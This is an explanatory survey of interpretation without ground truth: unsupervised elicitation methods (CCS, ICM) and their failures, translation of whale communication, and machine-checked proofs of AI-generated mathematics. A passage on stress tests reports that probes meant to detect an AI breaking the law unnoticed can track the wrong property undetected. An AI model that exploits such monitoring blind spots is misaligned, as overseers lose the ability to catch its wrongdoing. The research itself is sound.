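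### When the label needs the theory

Clio can describe conversations in everyday words because people already know what a job application or a dream is. Scientists exploring a new field may have no such words for what they find, or may have words they should not trust. *Automated Discoveries, Understanding, and Semantic Opacity* (2022), a conference paper in the philosophy of science, calls this problem semantic opacity. It occurs when scientists have to translate an unsupervised model's output into scientific concepts, but the knowledge they need to do so depends on theoretical assumptions about the field they are using the model to study.

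Suppose biologists cluster cells and find a group in which six genes are unusually active. To identify the cell type, they look up which known types use those genes. But the catalogue of known types is part of the theory they hoped to improve by clustering the cells. If the catalogue is wrong, they may misname the group, which will then look like further evidence for the catalogue. If the group is a new type, the catalogue has no name for it.

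This can happen even with a method as easy to follow as k-means, because people still have to name its groups. For the same reason, the paper argues, techniques that make models more interpretable are not well suited to the problem. The biologists might learn from a threshold tree that a cell belongs to the group if gene A is above a certain level, but they would still have to work out what the group is.

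A label that comes from a doubtful theory can still be tested in a way that doesn't depend on that theory. Suppose the catalogue suggests the label "cells damaged by heat". The biologists can take a fresh sample, heat half of it, measure the genes again, and assign each cell to the group with the nearest centre. If the label is right, more heated cells than unheated ones should fall into the labelled group. The result depends on a thermometer and some arithmetic, and it could contradict the catalogue.

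Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, similarly require explanations of neural networks to be falsifiable and to describe the causes at work inside the network. Historians can rarely run experiments on their material, but they can let others check their interpretations. Dobson (2021), in *Interpretable Outputs*, asks humanities researchers to publish what they extracted from the texts, together with the data readers need to judge its significance.

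This reply works only if somebody thinks of a rival label that predicts something different. Nobody would design an experiment to test whether a neuron is counting sentences or preparing a capital letter unless someone had thought it might be counting sentences. The reply also assumes that a suitable label exists. OpenAI noted that some neurons may represent concepts for which people have no words. Every label for such a neuron might score badly, but so would every label for a neuron that represented nothing, so the scores would not distinguish the two.

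The opposite assumption is that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise successfully to new cases. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They present it as a conjecture, and argue that without it, trying to explain networks from the inside would be hopeless. In related work, Ayonrinde proposes teaching people some of the concepts that machines use, so that people have more words to choose from when writing labels.

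## Using consistency in place of correct answers

Language models can answer some questions that the people asking them cannot. Even when nobody can mark the answers, people can check whether they are consistent. If a model's answers imply both that cats are mammals and that they are not, at least one answer is wrong, and a person can see this without knowing anything about cats. Several research teams have used this idea to draw answers from a model without giving it any correct ones, although false answers can also be consistent with each other.

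### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to know whether a model's internal activity separates true statements from false ones even when its text is wrong. A model that learns to imitate people will also imitate their mistakes. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), needs only a list of yes-or-no questions:

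1. Turn each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the network's activity at the end of each.
2. Subtract the average activity of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the most obvious difference between the two sets would be the last word.
3. Train a probe, a small classifier that reads the activity, to give each statement a number between 0 and 1. The number is meant to be the probability that the statement is true.
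4. Choose the probe with the lowest loss, averaged over all the questions:

$$\left[p(\text{yes}) - (1 - p(\text{no}))\right]^2 + \min\left(p(\text{yes}),\, p(\text{no})\right)^2$$

The first term penalises a pair of probabilities that do not add up to 1. The second penalises uncertain answers, since a probe that always returned 0.5 would otherwise have no loss. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two values of 0.5 give 0.25.

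On ten collections of questions, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time on average. Asking the models directly, and correcting for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2 per cent, and a probe trained on the correct answers gave 83.7 per cent. Those models are long out of date, but CCS caused excitement at the time because it seemed to detect something other than what the model was about to write. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions in front of the real ones, the direct accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent.

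### Why false answers can have zero loss

The table shows the probe's values for the answers "yes" and "no" to the questions "Are cats mammals?" and "Is 22 + 59 = 237?"

| The probe's answers | Cats | Sum | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Both wrong | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Yes to both | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| No to both | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |

The loss compares the two statements made from one question and never compares one question with another. With 100 questions, all $2^{100}$ ways of answering them have zero loss. Burns and colleagues acknowledged part of this. Their loss can't tell a set of answers from its exact opposite, so they marked each probe both ways and reported the better score. (They also describe how statements joined by "and" could in principle settle which way round is right.)

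In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that for any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters, a probe that reports this property has the lowest possible loss. They also proved that, with a small correction to make the loss treat "yes" and "no" alike, one can alter any probe to return any answers without changing its loss.

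The proofs establish that such probes exist, which does not mean that training will find them. A real probe only takes a weighted sum of the network's activity, so it can't report a property that the activity doesn't reflect in a simple way. But that still leaves many properties besides truth, and Farquhar and colleagues showed that the probe tends to pick up the most prominent one. They used film reviews, which the probe was supposed to sort into positive and negative, and a language model called Chinchilla. When they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, no better than chance. Many of the probes separated bananas from sheds perfectly. (The probes differed only in their random seeds.)

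Real data is unlikely to end in "Banana", so a more natural test introduced a character called Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and added her opinion of each review, chosen at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion regardless of the review. In a further experiment, the prompt described Alice's general attitude without giving her answer to any question, and nearly half of the probes still learned her opinion on the texts that it concerned. Ordinary text is full of opinions, often stated with more confidence than Alice's, so the same problem could arise even without a prompt that encourages it by calling her an infallible expert.

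Principal component analysis and k-means, which have no consistency term, made much the same mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues also note that in the original experiments, principal component analysis of the paired statements was 97 to 98 per cent as effective as CCS. So the consistency term seems to have contributed little, and most of the original success probably came from pairing the statements and subtracting the averages.

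Requiring the answers to meet more conditions might work better. A blog post by Hänni describes CCS as one case of a general strategy, in which researchers write down the relations that a concept must satisfy and search the network for something that satisfies them. This resembles what philosophers call Ramsification, which defines a theory's new terms as whatever makes the theory true. Hänni suspects that some convoluted meaning will always satisfy the relations as well as the intended one, and hopes to exclude it by searching only among features that the network uses. For truth, researchers could require the answers to obey all the rules of logic. This would probably exclude the number of letters in a question, but it would not exclude Alice's opinions if they were false and logically consistent. A language model may well represent such opinions, because doing so helps it predict what people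 like Alice write. Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to persist in more sophisticated methods.

### Internal coherence maximisation

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, do compare each answer with the others. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), takes a list of claims $x_i$ and looks for a set of true-or-false answers $y_i$ with the highest score:

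$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other claims and answers}) \;-\; I$$

To calculate $P$, the researchers take each claim in turn, show the language model all the other claims with their answers, and record the probability it assigns to this claim's answer. $P$ is the sum of these results, and it is high when the answers all seem to follow one idea that the model can pick up from the examples. $I$ is the number of contradictions between answers, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between $P$ and $I$.

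One example has four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Marking only the claims that favor honesty and correct code as true creates no contradiction, and each answer helps to predict the rest. Marking only the claims that favor lying and correct code as true creates no contradiction either, but the answers no longer follow one idea of harmlessness, so they predict one another badly.

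Calling everything true would also make the answers easy to predict. Suppose there are 100 claims in 50 contradictory pairs. If the model gives each answer a probability of 0.99 when all are "true", and 0.9 when all are correct, the sums of logarithms are about −1 and −10.5. With $\alpha = 50$, the value Wen and colleagues start from, the correct answers score about −527. The all-true answers score about −150, even after the penalty for 50 contradictions, each of which the formula counts twice. The penalty is too weak to prevent this, and Wen and colleagues did find that maximising the score alone left many contradictions. Their search therefore removes contradictions directly:

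1. Give about eight claims random answers.
2. Pick another claim, or return to an earlier one, and give it the answer that the model finds most probable in view of the rest.
3. If this contradicts an existing answer, try every consistent pair of answers to the two claims and keep the pair that scores best.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If it falls, keep the change only sometimes, and less often as the search goes on.

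Occasionally accepting a worse score helps the search escape a poor set of early answers. Starting with eight wrong answers instead of random ones lowered accuracy only moderately.

Wen and colleagues then trained models on ICM's answers and scored the models against an answer key. The table compares these models with models trained on other answers, and with CCS. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and the task in Alpaca is to judge which of two responses is more helpful and harmless.

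| Task | CCS | Trained on ICM's answers | Trained on correct answers | Trained on human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% | not reported |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% | not reported |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 68.0% | not reported | 65.5% |

The answer key for Alpaca was the majority opinion of four people. A model trained on ICM's answers predicted that majority better than one trained on the opinions of single annotators, but this doesn't mean that ICM judged helpfulness better than people do. Models are better than people at guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. People were right 60 per cent of the time, while a model shown ICM's answers as examples was right about 80 per cent of the time, as was one shown correct answers.

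The team also used ICM to compare 5,000 pairs of responses, then trained a chatbot based on Claude 4 Sonnet to produce the preferred kind. On average, it scored as well as a chatbot trained on Anthropic's human judgements, doing better on conversation and safety but worse on mathematics and code. Wen and colleagues still want people to write the principles that a chatbot should follow and to check that the model interprets them as intended.

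The method fails when the model does not already have a suitable idea. Wen and colleagues imagined a person who likes poems about the sun and used ICM to judge which of two poems was better, counting the one that mentioned the sun as correct. ICM did no better than guessing, which is reasonable because the task gave no information about the person's taste, but it still returned a full set of answers.

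### Replications and stress tests

In 2026 Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, including one of Wen's co-authors, examined why ICM works. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* found that much simpler methods close most of the same gap. On Alpaca, a model shown one example with a randomly chosen answer scored within one percentage point of a model shown correct examples. On Alpaca and GSM8K, training the model on its own direct answers, with contradictions removed, was almost enough. On these tasks the models mostly needed to learn what kind of answer people wanted.

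Training on correct answers kept its advantage when many were available. With more than ten times as many examples, its accuracy rose by about 10 points, while most of the simple methods did not improve or fell to between 50 and 55 per cent. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at this scale, partly because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of claims.

They also found that some information from the answer key had leaked into TruthfulQA, because the consistency rule links answers that the key marks the same way. For example, in a question about the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, the rule requires the answers naming a list of rival cities to be all true or all false. Since the cities can't all be the biggest, the answers must all be false. The 90.9 per cent may therefore be partly due to the answers that the method was supposed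 to do without.

When the team ran the official ICM program on Alpaca, its accuracy rose to about 75 per cent, then fell to about 46 per cent before it had labelled 256 claims. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings matched their own. Stopping at the peak would have given a good result, but nobody could have identified the peak without the correct answers.

All these tasks also had about as many true claims as false ones and no distracting property more prominent than truth, which made them easier. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduced harder tasks and used them to test CCS, principal component analysis and a method related to ICM that needs less compute and feeds a model's answers back to it as examples.

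The researchers first distracted the model by adding a character to the mathematics prompts who agreed with one of the solutions at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation lowered it by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. When the researchers asked whether statements by politicians and others were factually correct, nearly every method sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

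Next they trained the methods to spot malicious sequences of computer commands, using examples that were at least 99 per cent safe. They measured how often a method rated a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one, where guessing gives 0.5. No method trained without correct answers scored above 0.75. A probe trained on correct answers to a much easier task, deciding which of two numbers is larger, scored 0.87 on the larger of two models but only 0.67 on the smaller. They also mixed mathematics with political value judgements, which have no agreed answer, and the methods were about as confident on the politics as on the mathematics.

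Canavan and colleagues accept that some of the mixtures were unrealistic, but attempts to fix the methods made little difference. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) had proposed sorting the paired statements into clusters and subtracting the averages within each, which should remove a distraction like "Banana". Canavan and colleagues tried this, and also combined many probes, but found nothing reliable. They warn that such failures can go unnoticed. If people use one of these methods to detect an AI breaking the law in ways they wouldn't notice themselves, they won't be able to tell from its output that it is tracking the wrong property.

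### Where the right answers come from

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of when these methods should work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability under the language model, calculated one answer at a time:

$$\log_2 P(a_1) + \log_2 P(a_2 \mid a_1) + \log_2 P(a_3 \mid a_1, a_2) + \dots$$

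A set of answers with probability 1/1,024 has a coherence of −10 and takes 10 bits to write down in an efficient code based on the model. The most coherent answers therefore have the shortest description. Qiu and colleagues prove that preferring short descriptions gives the best guarantee of accuracy when people want to extend a few correct answers to new questions, provided the model is as close as possible to the process that produces correct answers. On their account, the supervision comes from the model's training text.

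Coherent answers about arithmetic tend to be right because most of what people write about arithmetic is right. But if most people who write about a subject share the same mistake, the most coherent answers will contain it.

ICM's score differs from this definition because it measures how well each answer can be predicted from all the others. Suppose a model gives a probability of 1 per cent each to the claims that the Moon landings were faked and that the astronauts lied about them, but 99 per cent to either claim if the other is true. Calling both true then earns nearly as high a predictability score as calling both false, since each answer supports the other, but the joint probability is about 1 per cent that both are true and 99 per cent that both are false. Qiu and colleagues connect this with a debate about reflective equilibrium, the philosophical method of adjusting principles and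 particular judgements until they agree. Some philosophers worry that judgements which support each other are merely circular.

People disagree about which answers to moral questions are correct. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to moral judgements and found that it outperformed pretrained models and chatbots on three benchmarks. *Internal Coherence Maximization for Unsupervised Persona-Conditioned Value Specification in Pluralistic Alignment*, a thesis, uses ICM to construct examples of particular groups' values. Groups that disagree can each have coherent values, so coherence alone cannot show which group is right.

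### Translating without a dictionary

Nobody can check a translation of sperm whale communication into English against a correct answer, because there are no bilingual texts and no speakers of both languages. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) define a correct translation as the one that an imaginary mermaid fluent in both languages would give. They then ask when a program could come close to her translations using recordings of the whales and a large amount of English.

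Their program searches a family of possible translators for the one whose English output is most plausible. A language model can estimate plausibility. For example, GPT-3 gave "The calf nursed from its mother" more than 1,000 times the probability of the same sentence with "father" in place of "mother".

A small Welsh example shows how this could work. Suppose the Welsh sentences are "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog", and the English ones say that sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks and herring eat tiny crustaceans. "Bwytaodd" is in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". "Siarc" is the only word that appears twice in one sentence, and only sharks eat their own kind, so "siarc" is "shark". Sharks also eat salmon, so "eog" must be "salmon", and salmon eat herring, so "bennog" is "herring".

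Goldwasser and colleagues turn this puzzle into a theorem about two webs of facts, one for each language. Let $n$ be the number of things that the English web covers, $r$ the number that the source language covers, and $d$ the average number of links per thing. Let $\alpha$ be the agreement between the webs, from just above 0 to 1, and $m$ the number of source sentences. With high probability, the error rate is at most a constant times

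$$\frac{\log n}{d\,\alpha^2} + \sqrt{\frac{r \log n}{\alpha^2 m}}$$

More recordings shrink only the second term. The first term depends on how much the languages have in common and how rich the webs are. If the agreement halves, each thing needs four times as many links to make up for it.

A second theorem assumes nothing about grammar. It relies on the fact that some sentences, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", are nonsense in any language. A wrong translator will sooner or later produce one. Suppose that each mistranslation has a 10 per cent chance of being nonsense. A translator that gets everything wrong survives 100 texts with probability $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000. Out of a million such translators about 27 would survive, but after 200 texts probably none would. In general the error is at most about

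$$\frac{\ln |\Theta|}{\alpha \min(m, |T|)}$$

where $|\Theta|$ is the number of possible translators, $\alpha$ is now the share of texts that are nonsense, and $|T|$ is the number of different texts in the source language. An animal with only a few dozen distinct messages gives the program only a few dozen tests, however long people record it. Translation is possible, then, if people can judge which English is plausible, the animals' messages are numerous and varied, the two languages share some common ground, and the translator is simple compared with the language. Goldwasser and colleagues checked the theorems on artificial languages. Whether whales meet the conditions is an open question.

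### The shuffling test

*On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) proposes a way to test a finished translator. The translator translates each turn of a conversation separately. A language model then sees the translated turns in their original order and in a shuffled order, and picks the one that makes more sense. The score is the share of comparisons in which the model picks the original order, so guessing gives 0.5.

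Each turn must be translated separately, because a program that saw the whole conversation could make up a coherent story about anything. If it can't see the other turns, any translations it makes up should make no more sense in one order than in another.

The test can identify a good translation only if the order of the conversation's turns matters. It matters in an imaginary example where a young whale asks its mother to go for a dive, she replies that they surfaced only ten breaths ago, and the young whale insists that it was fifty. But if a herd of cows keeps calling "I'm here. Where are you?", the calls make equal sense in any order, so even a perfect translator would score about 0.5.

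Paradise and colleagues tried the test on human languages, where they could compare its scores with scores based on existing English versions. Fifteen OpenAI models translated 100 Wikipedia articles from ten languages with little written material online. The correlation between the two kinds of score was 0.54 for single articles and 0.96 for the fifteen models' average scores. On ten languages that GPT-5 invented to be unlike human ones, the correlation across models was 0.78. The test therefore seems much better at ranking translators than at judging a single translation. These models had some knowledge of each language, or at least a description of it, and no program has either for whales.

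Some bad translators would still score well. Paradise and colleagues mention one that translates only numbers. If every turn began with a number that rose by one each time, this translator could get a perfect score. They say that anyone who read the output would notice.

A more fluent invention would be harder to notice. Suppose that whales always begin with a certain call, and that a program translates it as "Hello" and makes up pleasant, interchangeable remarks for everything else. Four turns have 23 other orders. In 18 of them "Hello" is no longer first, and the judge prefers the original. In the other 5 the judge has to guess. The program's expected score is

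$$\frac{18 + 2.5}{23} \approx 0.89$$

although it recognises a single call. Even "Hello" may be wrong, since the call could be a warning or a sound that whales make when they surface. A program that consistently replaced "squid" with "shrimp" could also keep its score, because the conversation would hang together just as well.

Playing the call to whales and watching what they do might separate a greeting from a warning. Yossi Yovel and Oded Rechavi, in *AI and the Doctor Dolittle challenge*, stress how hard it is to determine the context of animal sounds that an AI generates. According to Ynetnews' *Talking to animals as people fantasize*, they want controlled experiments that measure the animal's response. Paradise and colleagues prefer to avoid such experiments where possible because they can harm the animals. Sperm whales that heard recordings of killer whales broke off their dives, and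 song sparrows exposed to the sounds of predators raised about 40 per cent fewer young. Paradise and colleagues also calculate that, if recording is cheap enough compared with experiments, a program can learn nearly as much from recordings alone while translation is still crude. They accept that experiments may become worthwhile for finer distinctions, which may include telling a greeting from a warning.

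## Machine-checked proof as an agreed procedure that ends the checking

Mathematicians rarely argue for long about whether a proof is correct. If two of them disagree, they go through it together until they find a faulty step or the doubter runs out of objections. Some proofs are too long for this, and many mathematicians now accept a computer's check of those instead. That acceptance took decades, and the debate began with the four color theorem, which is about coloring maps.

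### A proof that nobody could read

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough for any flat map if regions that share a border must have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in the 1970s. They supposed that some maps need five colours, considered the smallest such map, and showed two things:

1. The smallest map must contain at least one of 1,834 particular arrangements of regions.
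2. It can't contain any of them. Replacing the arrangement with something simpler gives a smaller map, for which four colours are enough, and there is always a way to turn that colouring into one for the original map.

So no such map exists. Appel and Haken did much of the first part by hand, but the second part needed a computer. Some of the arrangements have a ring of 14 regions around them, and there are 199,291 ways to colour such a ring with four colours, even without counting swaps of one colour for another. The philosophers Duede and Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, put the running time at over a month. They add that nobody has since found a proof that people can check without a computer. (They describe the computer's task more simply, as finding four-colourings for 1,834 graphs.)

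In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting computer-assisted proofs made mathematics partly empirical. Mathematicians cannot survey such a proof, so they believe the theorem because a computer ran to the end and reported success. Their reasoning therefore also assumes that carefully written programs reliably output true claims. Pure reason can't establish this, just as it can't establish that a thermometer is accurate. Tymoczko compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary Martian genius whose colleagues have found him right so often that they start to accept theorems on his word alone.

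Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied that mathematics had in some sense always been empirical, so the computer had changed nothing important. Someone who adds a long column of figures by hand also relies on equipment, namely her eyes and brain.

Tyler Burge rejected Tymoczko's conclusion altogether in 1998. A mathematician in the middle of a proof may rely on a lemma, a minor result that she remembers proving the day before, without testing her memory. Her conclusion depends on the reasoning she remembers, which includes no claim about her brain. Burge thinks that she has *a priori* grounds for the lemma (grounds that don't depend on experience), although she would lose them if she discovered that she had misremembered. He says the same about relying on Appel and Haken's computer, because it carried out the reasoning they would have done themselves, only faster. By contrast, if a genius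 gives explanations that nobody can follow, a good track record provides only inductive grounds for believing them, like those for trusting a thermometer.

Burge's reply works well for Appel and Haken, who knew what their program was doing at every stage, but less well for the many mathematicians who never read it. For them, the theorem depended on hundreds of pages of diagrams and a single program that few people had examined.

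Georges Gonthier removed most of this difficulty in 2005. He started from a simpler proof, published in the 1990s, that needs only 633 arrangements. With help from Benjamin Werner, he wrote out the whole argument, including the part that people had done by hand, in a form that the proof checker Coq could verify. Mathematicians then had to trust Coq, which people were already using for other proofs, instead of a program written for one theorem.

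### What a proof checker does

A formal proof spells out every step, down to the basic rules of logic. A very short one might look like this:

1. A (assumed)
2. If A, then B (assumed)
3. If B, then C (assumed)
4. B (from 1 and 2)
5. C (from 4 and 3)

To test line 4, a program checks that line 2 has the form "if X, then Y", that X matches line 1, and that Y matches line 4. It does not need the meanings of A and B. A clerk could do the same with a pencil, using the kind of comparison Wittgenstein thought a proof should allow.

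Most mathematicians who do this work use a checker called Lean. Its logic is richer than the example's, but a small core program still tests each step against fixed rules. People or AI models can find the proof in any way, because the program checks only the finished steps. They can also build on Mathlib, a shared library that contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). In *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), the mathematician Mitchell Taylor gives this library as his main reason for using Lean and offers instructions for colleagues who want to verify their own papers.

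In 1998 Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, the conjecture that no packing of equal balls is denser than a grocer's stack of oranges. His proof relied on long computer calculations. After years of work, the referees could say only that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct. Hales then led a project to write a formal proof, which took about 20 work-years and ran to some 500,000 lines.

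AI has made formal proofs much faster to produce. In September 2026 Anthropic's models produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. By November the company could do it in 30 hours, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports. The same column describes how Harald Helfgott announced in 2013 that he had proved that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. Readers found problems, he believed he had fixed them, and the argument grew to more than 500 pages. A formal proof settled the matter in November 2026.

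### What people still have to check

The checker establishes that a proof proves the formal statement at the top of the file. People have to make sure that this statement means what they think it means. Consider the twin prime conjecture, that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two. Someone might write it as follows:

> For every number n there is a number p such that, if p is greater than n, then p and p + 2 are both prime.

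This statement is trivially true, although it looks right. If p = 0, then p is never greater than n, so the "if" clause is false and the rest doesn't matter. Lean would accept a very short proof of it. The correct version requires a p that *is* greater than n and for which p and p + 2 are both prime.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example of the opposite mistake. This version says that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ when $n$ is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed. This mistake is the less dangerous of the two because nobody will be able to prove the statement.

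A reader who knows Lean would catch either error quickly. But some statements depend on long chains of definitions that are not yet in Mathlib. One attempt to state the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines beyond what Mathlib contains. The startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills tens of thousands of pages, and its statement relied on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it.

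That is evidence, but it is limited. The theorem gives a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite groups. If a wrong definition left one of them off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. But the proof could still go through if a wrong definition added something that doesn't belong, because every building block would still be on the list.

A finished proof should also contain no gaps and no unexpected axioms, which is simpler to check. Lean's keyword "sorry" lets an author leave a gap in a proof to fill later, and authors can also add their own axioms. Somebody other than the author should also rerun Lean on the proof, which can take a powerful computer. When Anthropic sent the Xena author its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He declined to comment on the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores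 and 500 gigabytes.

### Opaque models and a transparent checker

Duede and Davey ask whether Burge's argument extends to neural networks. Suppose somebody trains a network to recognise which graphs need no more than four colours, and it makes no mistakes on test cases. It then classifies 1,834 new graphs as needing no more than four. People would have strong inductive grounds for believing this, but nobody could say what procedure the network had followed. The network is in the same position as Burge's genius, so its output alone gives no *a priori* knowledge. If the network instead picked out one graph as an exception, and a person confirmed by hand that it needed more than four colours, that person would know this *a priori* from their own check.

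Duede and Davey propose that when a proof is too long for any person to check, the model write it out formally and people run a checker on it. People understand the checker's procedure and could in principle say at any moment which step it had reached and which rule it was applying, just as Appel and Haken could say which arrangement their program was working on. Duede and Davey conclude that people can then know the theorem *a priori*, even if they can't follow the proof or the model that found it.

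Actual checkers are somewhat less reliable than the one in this argument. In 2026 Lean's developers had to fix a soundness bug, a fault that could let the program accept a proof of something false. Duede and Davey can allow for this, because on their view people keep their grounds for accepting a result only as long as they have no reason to suspect the checker. After a bug is found, people can recheck old proofs on the corrected version. The argument also covers only the formal statement. Someone who misread the faulty twin prime statement as the twin prime conjecture would have *a priori* knowledge only of the faulty statement.

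The mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes claims verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He doesn't think he knows a result until he has studied it and convinced himself. This is close to Tymoczko's worry about Simon, and it seems fair for readers who see only the words "checked in Lean". But unlike Simon's colleagues, those readers could learn to read the statement, rerun the check, or even write a second checker.

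### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial results for 372 open problems. An expert who spent a week on each manuscript would take about 14 years to read them all. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result used, on average, roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error broke an argument in one of them and a construction on which the other two depended. None of the three came with Lean code. Three cases are too few to prove much, but a proof checker would catch a wrong sign that a reader might miss on page 80. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted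 another 14 manuscripts that needed repairs, which they regard as normal for research at this level.

About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but the code doesn't always check the main result. Xena found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, the code for manuscript 194, which concerns an algebra question from 1960 called Lech's multiplicity conjecture, proves one of the paper's corollaries rather than its main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. Other counts are lower. Leech and colleagues give 42 per cent for complete formal proofs, and Quanta Magazine gives about a third.

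Even where the code was complete, someone had to compare the formal statements with the original problems. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the two matched. A month later the Xena author had still not tested many of the manuscripts, though he had no reason to expect failures.

How hard this is varies a great deal. The most celebrated result was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis about how the prime numbers are distributed. The written proof is 199 pages long, but the formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, the central object in the problem. A number theorist can read the statement in a few minutes, and other people have already repeated the check, so very little is left to dispute.

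### Correct proofs that people do not yet understand

The release also included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The next day, Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that this proof had a Lean certificate but that almost nobody had understood any of the new proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards this conjecture for much of her career. She called the paper containing the proof "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". She had to ask another AI model what one central construction was supposed to do, and the model pieced the answer together from claims scattered through the text.

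Several of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) expected the solutions to take a long time to digest. Henry Wilton thought it would take months to check and try to absorb the proofs he cared about. Nicholas Williams wrote that "the end goal must always be human understanding". Roman Sauer, however, recognised one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two very different problems.

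That kind of recognition seems to help. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes how number theorists made sense of the quasi-Riemann proof within two weeks. Two of them, Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, had pioneered some of the techniques it uses. Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". They could look for connections between things they already knew, while Moshkovitz faced a construction unlike any in her field.

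A formal proof may not help people who are struggling with the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI translating a proof into Lean succeeds as soon as Lean accepts the result, even if the argument has changed. They examined OpenAI's September proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can blow up, and found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. The formal proof can still establish the theorem, provided the theorem is stated correctly in Lean. But a student who works through the written proof is studying an argument that nobody has checked by machine.

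Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program could resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. They show that this task is harder than the halting problem, the classic example of a problem no program can solve. This rules out a fully automatic guarantee for all texts, but it doesn't prevent people from settling what nine particular lines mean.

Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), who are experts in formal proof, welcome the new tools in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* but fear that a rush to formalise everything could do lasting damage. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops on understanding the major results, and that mathematicians who advise the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion". Aaronson gives a practical reason for trying to understand the results, since people who understood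 the new ideas could use them to do other things.

### Why a grouping has no proof checker

The October manuscripts are not purely unsupervised output. OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe how the company trained the model, but developers also train language models of this kind with feedback. Mathematics suits such training unusually well, because a proof checker can mark each attempt right or wrong. The episode still shows how much people can settle about work they haven't understood once they agree on how to check it.

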